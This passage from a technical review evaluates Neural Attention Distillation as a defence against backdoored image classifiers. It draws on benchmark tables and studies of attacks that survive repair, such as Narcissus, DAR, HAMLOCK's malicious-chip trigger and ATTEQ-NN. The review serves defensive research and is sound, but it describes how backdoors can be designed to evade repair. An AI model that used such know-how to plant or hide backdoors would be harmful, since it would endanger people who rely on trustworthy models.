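The effect of the poisoning rate also depends on the network. On DenseNet-161, the ASR of BadNets after NAD rose from 3.8% at 1% poisoning to 18.3% at 5% and 68.7% at 10%. On VGG-19, it was much lower at 10% than at 5%. Wu and colleagues note the difference but do not identify its cause.

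### CIFAR-100 and Narcissus

NAD does much better in the 2025 study by Abad and colleagues, at least on CIFAR-100. They averaged the results over attacks and architectures at each poisoning rate. PDB, the closest competitor, plants a second, harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's.

| Poisoning rate | NAD, ASR | NAD, clean accuracy | PDB, ASR | PDB, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
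| None | 0.6% | 68.3% | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| 0.5% | 32.0% | 65.1% | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| 1% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 64.8% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 61.8% | 22.0% | 62.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 62.1% | 20.7% | 60.5% |

The two methods perform nearly equally, but PDB requires the defender to control the original training, which NAD does not. Among the defences that work on an already trained network, NAD has the best combination of ASR and accuracy here. I-BAU, which also repairs a trained network, left a similar ASR of about 25%, but its clean accuracy was only about 39%.

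Attack success rates without any defence were also lower than in BackdoorBench. On CIFAR-100, they averaged about 59% for Blended and about 43% for WaNet, compared with 98% for BadNets. Some of the low rates after repair therefore reflect attacks that were already failing about half the time.

The table's averages fall at higher poisoning rates, as in BackdoorBench, but they cover different attacks at different rates. Narcissus is a clean-label attack and each CIFAR-100 class makes up only 1% of the data, so Abad and colleagues could not run it at 5% or 20%. Its absence alone could explain the drop from 33.2% to 20.5%. If the other four attacks had averaged 20.5% at both rates, the ASR of Narcissus at 1% poisoning would have had to be about 84% for the overall average to reach 33.2%. Without any defence, its ASR ranged from 47% to 84% depending on the architecture, so this would be at the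 top of that range.

This estimate assumes equal numbers of runs for each attack, but it is consistent with the study's conclusion about triggers. Abad and colleagues found that NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of small or simply added triggers to 1% or less, while Narcissus evaded defences that inspect pixels or weights. Two other defences suppressed Narcissus, but only by reducing clean accuracy below 10%. Narcissus is probably resilient because its trigger imitates features found in clean training images, so fine-tuning doesn't remove the response to those features from the teacher or the student.

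At least one attack other than Narcissus must have survived NAD. Narcissus was absent at 5% poisoning, yet the average attack success rate across the remaining four attacks was still 20.5%. If NAD held two of those four to 1%, the other two must have averaged about 40%.

NAD also lowered accuracy considerably on unpoisoned networks. The four architectures average about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ordinary training, but unpoisoned networks averaged 68.3% after NAD. A defender who applies NAD as a precaution could therefore lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy even if the network has no backdoor.

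Much of this loss probably comes from the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. NAD left the three convolutional networks with clean accuracy between the mid-60s and the mid-70s and an ASR of about 25%. For the average over all four networks to be about 64%, the transformer must have fallen from 91% to around 60% or lower. In BackdoorBench, plain fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 with the BadNets backdoor similarly cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.58% to 42.00%. NAD's teacher comes from the same kind of fine-tuning, so it would lose accuracy too.

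### Collapse on ImageNet-1K

NAD works well on MNIST, where ASR was roughly 10 to 18% for every trigger and clean accuracy stayed above 90%. If Abad and colleagues included images already in the target class when calculating ASR, which alone would add about 10 points, NAD may have removed the backdoors almost completely.

NAD failed completely on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. It reduced the networks' clean accuracy from between 58% and 82% to 0.1% at every poisoning rate, including zero.

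A network that gives the same answer for every image has an accuracy of 0.1%, because one image in a thousand belongs to that class. The ASRs also suggest that the repaired networks did this. They were 50.0% at four of the five poisoning rates, including zero, where there was no backdoor to activate. A network that always gives one answer has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% if it isn't, so an average of 50% would mean that half the repaired networks always answered with the target class. The ASR at the fifth rate was 42.9%, about three sevenths, which would fit three networks out of seven.

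These ASRs therefore don't show whether NAD can remove a backdoor on ImageNet-1K, but they do show that its default settings can ruin a network's accuracy there. I-BAU and another defence, Reback, also ruined accuracy on this dataset, and PDB failed to finish. Only Metasift combined a near-zero ASR with high accuracy, but it picks out clean images before training begins, so someone who receives a finished network can't use it.

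The original tests of NAD and ARGD used only simple datasets, which is typical of the field. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

### Variation between runs

Each result in BackdoorBench's main tables comes from a single run, and all runs use the same random seed. Wu and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with five seeds and found mostly small variation, though it was larger for Neural Cleanse and a training-time defence called ABL. The repeat included fine-tuning but not NAD. Differences of about a point between NAD and fine-tuning therefore mean little, but the changes from 97% to 11% in the poisoning-rate results are much too large to dismiss as noise on that evidence.

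Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets at 0.5% poisoning, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them. Two runs of the same defence can therefore look equally good to the defender but leave different amounts of the backdoor behind.

### Would better settings have saved it?

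NAD is sensitive to β, so testing it with fixed settings may understate its performance. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of settings "may (and probably did)" underestimate several defences. This objection applies more to some results than to others.

The objection to using default settings is strongest for ImageNet-1K, where the reported network has an accuracy of 0.1%. A defender would notice this immediately and try a lower learning rate or a smaller β. Nobody would deploy the reported network, so the failure reflects the defaults more than what NAD could achieve with careful tuning.

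On CIFAR-10, the defender gets no such warning. After NAD, the network with the Blended backdoor had a clean accuracy of 93.10% and an ASR of 99.06%. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, so the repair would have looked successful. Accuracy fell only slightly, so a defender willing to lose several points, as ANP's settings allowed, might have done better with a larger β, but judging by Wu and colleagues' test of the loss weight, a β large enough to weaken Blended would probably have reduced accuracy by much more than that.

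A larger β also cannot correct a teacher that still has the backdoor. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, Blended, CL and SIG still had ASRs above 96%, so a teacher fine-tuned for 10 epochs almost certainly kept those backdoors too. In these cases, a higher learning rate for the teacher or a teacher trained from scratch may matter more than β, but neither benchmark included these changes.

Testing this would take fairly little work, because Wu and colleagues have released their backdoored networks. Someone could run NAD on the Blended and SIG networks with several teachers and values of β, choose among the results using clean accuracy alone, and then measure the ASR.

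## Attacks and tests beyond the standard benchmarks

The Blended and Narcissus attacks often survive NAD in the benchmarks, though neither was designed to evade it. Other attacks violate one of NAD's assumptions, which are that clean images carry no trace of the backdoor, that the whole backdoor is in the weights, and that fine-tuning a copy of the network weakens the backdoor.

### Patterns that clean images already contain

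*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DAR that uses patterns found in ordinary images as triggers, whereas most triggers never occur in such images. A few percent of the training images contain the pattern naturally, and the attacker changes only their labels. Spatial DAR uses a pattern in one small part of the image, and Frequency DAR uses broad variations in brightness and colour.

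The main test was ordinary knowledge distillation from a backdoored network to a new one, using clean ImageNet images. Conventional backdoors disappear because the new network never sees the trigger, but DAR passes to the new network. The abstract gives an attack success rate (ASR) above 96% after distillation, but the full results range from 94.83% to 98.96%.

None of this shows how DAR fares against NAD. Lee and colleagues list NAD among their defences, but their results table has no figures for it. Their distillation test also differs from NAD in important ways, because its student starts from scratch and copies the predictions of a fully backdoored teacher, whereas NAD uses a fine-tuned teacher to repair the backdoored network itself.

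Their results for plain fine-tuning are a better guide, because fine-tuning produces NAD's teacher. The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-50, for a ResNet-18 distilled from it, and for the same ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on 1% of the training data:

| Attack | Before | New network after distillation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 0.0% |
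| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 92.3% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| Spatial DAR | 99.95% | 96.23% | 35.2% |
| Frequency DAR | 100% | 96.65% | 99.8% |

The results in the last two columns show little agreement. The Blend backdoor disappears in distillation but survives fine-tuning completely. Spatial DAR survives distillation but loses most of its effect in fine-tuning. Surviving distillation on clean data is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor would survive NAD.

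Frequency DAR is the more worrying version, at least on the ResNet-50, where a NAD teacher made by the same fine-tuning would keep nearly all of the backdoor. On a ResNet-18, however, fine-tuning cut the ASR of Frequency DAR to 3.0% and clean accuracy from 68.17% to 54.7%. Accuracy fell by only about 5.5 points on the ResNet-50. This fits the earlier evidence that a repair has to change a network considerably to remove some backdoors.

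Unlike a corner patch, DAR's pattern can also appear in ordinary images, which could help the defender. If 3% of ordinary images contain the pattern, then about 3% of the clean set does too, with correct labels. The classification loss therefore has direct counterexamples to the backdoor, which it never has with BadNets. Giving the correct labels more influence during distillation did weaken Spatial DAR. When Lee and colleagues reduced the weight on the teacher's outputs from 0.7 to 0.5, the student's ASR fell from 94.83% to 52.51%. For Frequency DAR, it fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%.

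The attention loss could work against those labels. On clean images that contain the pattern, a teacher that still has the backdoor will probably respond to it, and the student would learn to keep that response by matching the teacher's attention maps. Clean images don't contain a conventional trigger, so the teacher's maps on them show no such response. Whether the labels or the maps would have the stronger effect is an open question that running NAD on these networks could answer.

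Lee and colleagues picked out the eight channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then ranked their contribution on 20,000 clean images against that of other channels. These channels ranked around the 16th percentile for BadNets, and around the 52nd and 56th for the two versions of DAR. With DAR, the network regularly uses these channels on clean images, so training can change them, and dormant neurons don't explain why the backdoor persists. Removing it is difficult because the network's ordinary task also depends on these channels. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why Frequency DAR is harder to remove, since its pattern is concentrated in certain classes and helps the network recognise them.

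Other repairs had mixed success. A method that prunes channels without using any data removed Spatial DAR from both networks but left Frequency DAR at 97% or higher.

### Backdoors that lie partly outside the weights

NAD can repair only the weights it trains. The test in which it trained a vision encoder that the attacker had left unchanged is a mild example. HAMLOCK (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) is an attack that deliberately puts part of the backdoor outside the network, in the chip that runs it. One to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, but the network still classifies the image correctly. A malicious circuit in the chip detects the response and changes the final output.

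The two single-neuron versions of the attack raise the network's ASR from at most 0.6% without the malicious chip to 100% with it. After Amgain and colleagues ran NAD on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, both versions still had an ASR of 100% on all three datasets. The three-neuron version's ASR fell only slightly, from 96–97% to 95.4–95.7%.

NAD had little chance against this attack because the part that causes the misclassification is in the chip, which training cannot change. The network itself classifies triggered images correctly, so even a defender who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong with its predictions. The only trace of the attack in the weights is the strong response of a few neurons.

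A repair is also useless if the backdoor is inserted after it. In one of the two scenarios that Amgain and colleagues consider, the victim trains a clean network and sends it to a chip manufacturer, who then alters both the weights and the hardware. They argue that the victim cannot practically read the weights back from the chip to check them. They limit this threat to custom chips for small devices, excluding ordinary GPUs and CPUs.

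The repaired ImageNet networks in these runs had accuracies of 65.0% to 65.2%, slightly higher than before the repair, whereas accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 0.1% after NAD in the study by Abad and colleagues. NAD evidently doesn't have to ruin a network trained on ImageNet, which supports the explanation that the default settings caused the drop. A gentle repair would also leave more of a backdoor in place, but this hardly matters for HAMLOCK, because its circuit in the chip would survive a harsh repair too.

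### Triggers fitted to the network

ATTEQ-NN, from 2022, computes its trigger from the network under attack and places it where it has the most influence on the prediction. The training procedure also keeps the backdoored network close to a clean one. Its developers ran NAD against it on six datasets. They ran the same test on RobNet, an earlier attack designed to resist defences, which makes a useful comparison because it also worked well on every dataset before the repair:

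| Dataset | ATTEQ-NN, before | ATTEQ-NN, after NAD | RobNet, before | RobNet, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% | 99.19% | 95.62% | 10.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.58% | 94.23% | 99.49% | 9.47% |
| GTSRB | 99.75% | 90.14% | 99.51% | 5.36% |
| ImageNette | 92.16% | 90.56% | 81.98% | 7.05% |
| VGG-Flower, small images | 99.50% | 92.50% | 99.50% | 29.00% |
| VGG-Flower, large images | 83.00% | 80.00% | 76.50% | 16.00% |

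NAD lowered the attack success rate of ATTEQ-NN by only 4.5 points on average. It worked far better against RobNet, although both attacks withstood pruning, so a backdoor that resists one kind of repair may not resist another. A poor implementation is unlikely to explain NAD's failure against ATTEQ-NN, since the same code removed most of the other backdoors.

The ATTEQ-NN paper suggests that NAD fails because the attack's backdoored network is already so close to a clean one. This is plausible, since fine-tuning changes a network little when it already fits the clean images. But the paper tests this explanation only on a method for detecting backdoored networks, which caught ATTEQ-NN once the training step that keeps the network close to a clean one was removed. It does not repeat the comparison with NAD.

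In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang and colleagues later re-tested the attack with 5% clean data. On CIFAR-10, NAD lowered the ASR from 99.63% to 99.27%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 99.47%. They point out that the trigger can overlap the main object, which makes it harder to remove. But position can't be the whole explanation, because NAD removed the BadNets trigger that Li and colleagues placed in the centre of the image.

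Their results on CIFAR-100 are more informative about how NAD works:

| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | ASR, before | ASR, after NAD | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.27% | 8.71% | 65.95% | 43.58% |
| WaNet | 96.82% | 2.76% | 62.15% | 47.71% |
| Blended | 99.37% | 46.83% | 67.67% | 41.76% |
| ATTEQ-NN | 100% | 100% | 70.85% | 53.68% |

NAD lowered the accuracy of the network with the ATTEQ-NN backdoor by 17 points but did not reduce the attack success rate. It removed almost all of the WaNet backdoor with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy. If NAD worked simply by damaging the network and retraining it, the ATTEQ-NN backdoor should have been weakened at least somewhat. Either this backdoor depends on features that the damage did not affect, or training on clean data restored it along with the ordinary task.

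Attention maps can still help against the attack. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which matches the maps of shallow layers to those of the deepest layer, lowered the ASR of ATTEQ-NN to 8.41% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.98% on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and ANP all left it at 100%. They credit the extra classifiers that the method attaches to the shallow layers, whose additional neurons may help the network separate the trigger from the object. They present no independent results for this method, and another group should test it because it did so much better than every competitor.

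*DEFEAT* (2022) also adapts its trigger and reaches an ASR close to 100%. It lists NAD among the defences that have difficulty detecting it, which presumably means that the backdoor survived, since NAD repairs networks and does not detect backdoors. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends ATTEQ-NN to vision transformers, where its ASR is between 95% and 99.9% on the same six datasets. Plain fine-tuning already damages such networks badly, so a defender would have less room to strengthen the repair.

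### A faint trigger that NAD removes

A backdoor that is hard to see can still be easy to remove. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) designed a backdoor to pass from a teacher to its students during ordinary knowledge distillation. They chose a nearly invisible trigger that has little effect on a clean network, then very gently fine-tuned a trained network to respond to it. The backdoor reached the students in most of their tests, with an ASR above 96% in the CIFAR-10 runs they used for the comparison with NAD.

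Running NAD on the teacher removed it. The fourth column gives the share of triggered images that a clean network of the same type assigns to the target class:

| Network | ASR, before | ASR, after NAD | Clean network | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.97% | 5.76% | 4.89% | 87.97% | 70.67% |
| VGG-16 | 99.89% | 5.79% | 4.43% | 86.14% | 77.12% |
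| RegNet-Y | 99.88% | 11.10% | 10.31% | 87.31% | 63.01% |

After the repair, all three networks responded to the trigger only about one percentage point more often than a clean network does. Without that comparison, RegNet-Y's 11.10% response rate would look like a partial failure. Most studies of NAD omit it.

Wang and Zhao attribute the result to how the backdoor reaches the students. The backdoor slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean images, and the students copy those changes. Wang and Zhao think the backdoor can spread because the changes are so slight, but that fine-tuning and attention matching easily overwrite them for the same reason.

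That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler one. NAD lowered these networks' accuracy by 9 to 24 points, so it changed them drastically, and the attention loss may have contributed little to removing the backdoor. Wang and Zhao did not report results for fine-tuning alone. The attacker had also poisoned 30% of the training images, and backdoors are often easier to remove when so much of the training data is poisoned. A defender who saw accuracy fall from 87% to 63% would probably choose a weaker repair, which might leave some of the backdoor behind.

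Wang and Zhao also question how researchers measure resistance to repair, because some optimised triggers work even on networks that have no backdoor. In their re-implementation of ADBA, an earlier attack on distillation, the trigger alone sent 94.41% of images to the target class on a clean ResNet-34. Removing a backdoor could not bring such a trigger's ASR down to a few percent, because most of the effect doesn't come from a backdoor. Wang and Zhao suspect this accounts for much of the apparent resilience of earlier attacks.

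NAD seems to have failed to remove a real backdoor when tested against ATTEQ-NN on CIFAR-100. ATTEQ-NN's trigger is also computed from a network, so the same doubt could apply to it. But after the repair by Zhang and colleagues, the trigger worked on only 0.98% of images, although the network still had 61.23% accuracy. A trigger that worked on any competent network would have kept working after the repair.

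### Erased or only suppressed?

A low ASR after repair shows that the original trigger no longer changes the network's predictions, but the network may still respond to the trigger internally, and the backdoor may be easy to bring back. This matters if the owner later trains the repaired network on new data, some of which an attacker may have supplied.

In HAMLOCK, the network almost never misclassifies a triggered image, but the chip can still detect the trigger from a single neuron after NAD. This shows that NAD can leave a strong internal response to a trigger in a network whose ASR, measured in software, is close to zero. The result is not direct evidence about ordinary backdoors, because HAMLOCK's neuron was never meant to change the prediction by itself.

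Wang and Zhao's results with student models, by contrast, suggest that NAD does more than hide the backdoor. Students of the unrepaired teachers had an ASR of 96.63% to 99.30%. When NAD had repaired the teachers first, their students' ASR was between 3.23% and 9.80%, slightly below that of students with clean teachers. If the repair had only hidden the backdoor at the last layer or shifted the threshold for activating it, the teachers' outputs might still have passed some trace of it to the students.

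However, distillation can miss a fully active backdoor. In one variant of BackWeak, the teacher had an ASR of 100% and its students stayed at about 4%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the BadNets network had an ASR of 99.11% and its student had 0.11%. A clean student therefore rules out only the kind of backdoor that shows in a teacher's outputs on clean images. The test is fairly meaningful for BackWeak, which was designed to be that kind, but it would provide almost no evidence that a repaired BadNets network is free of its backdoor.

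Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether a backdoor can return after repair, using their own method, which is related to NAD. They continued training the repaired network on unlabelled images, up to 75% of which contained the trigger. The network labelled these images itself whenever it was confident enough. If the backdoor had still been partly active, the network could have labelled triggered images as the target class and so strengthened it. For BadNets, Blended and LF, the ASR stayed at or below 1.21% whatever the share of poisoned images. For ATTEQ-NN, it was 6.06% with no poisoned images and between 9.25% and 10.1% with them.

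The experiment could expose an active backdoor. When the network went to the unlabelled images without being repaired first, the Blended attack kept an ASR of 99.93%. It was still a mild test, because an attacker with access to later training data would label triggered images as the target class, and the experiment gave the network no such labels.

In Li and colleagues' BadNets runs, ASR rose temporarily as clean accuracy recovered, which also suggests that some of a backdoor can return. A direct test would be to train a network repaired by NAD and a network that was never backdoored on a few triggered images labelled as the target class, and count how many images each needs before the trigger works. If the repaired network needed far fewer, NAD would have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.
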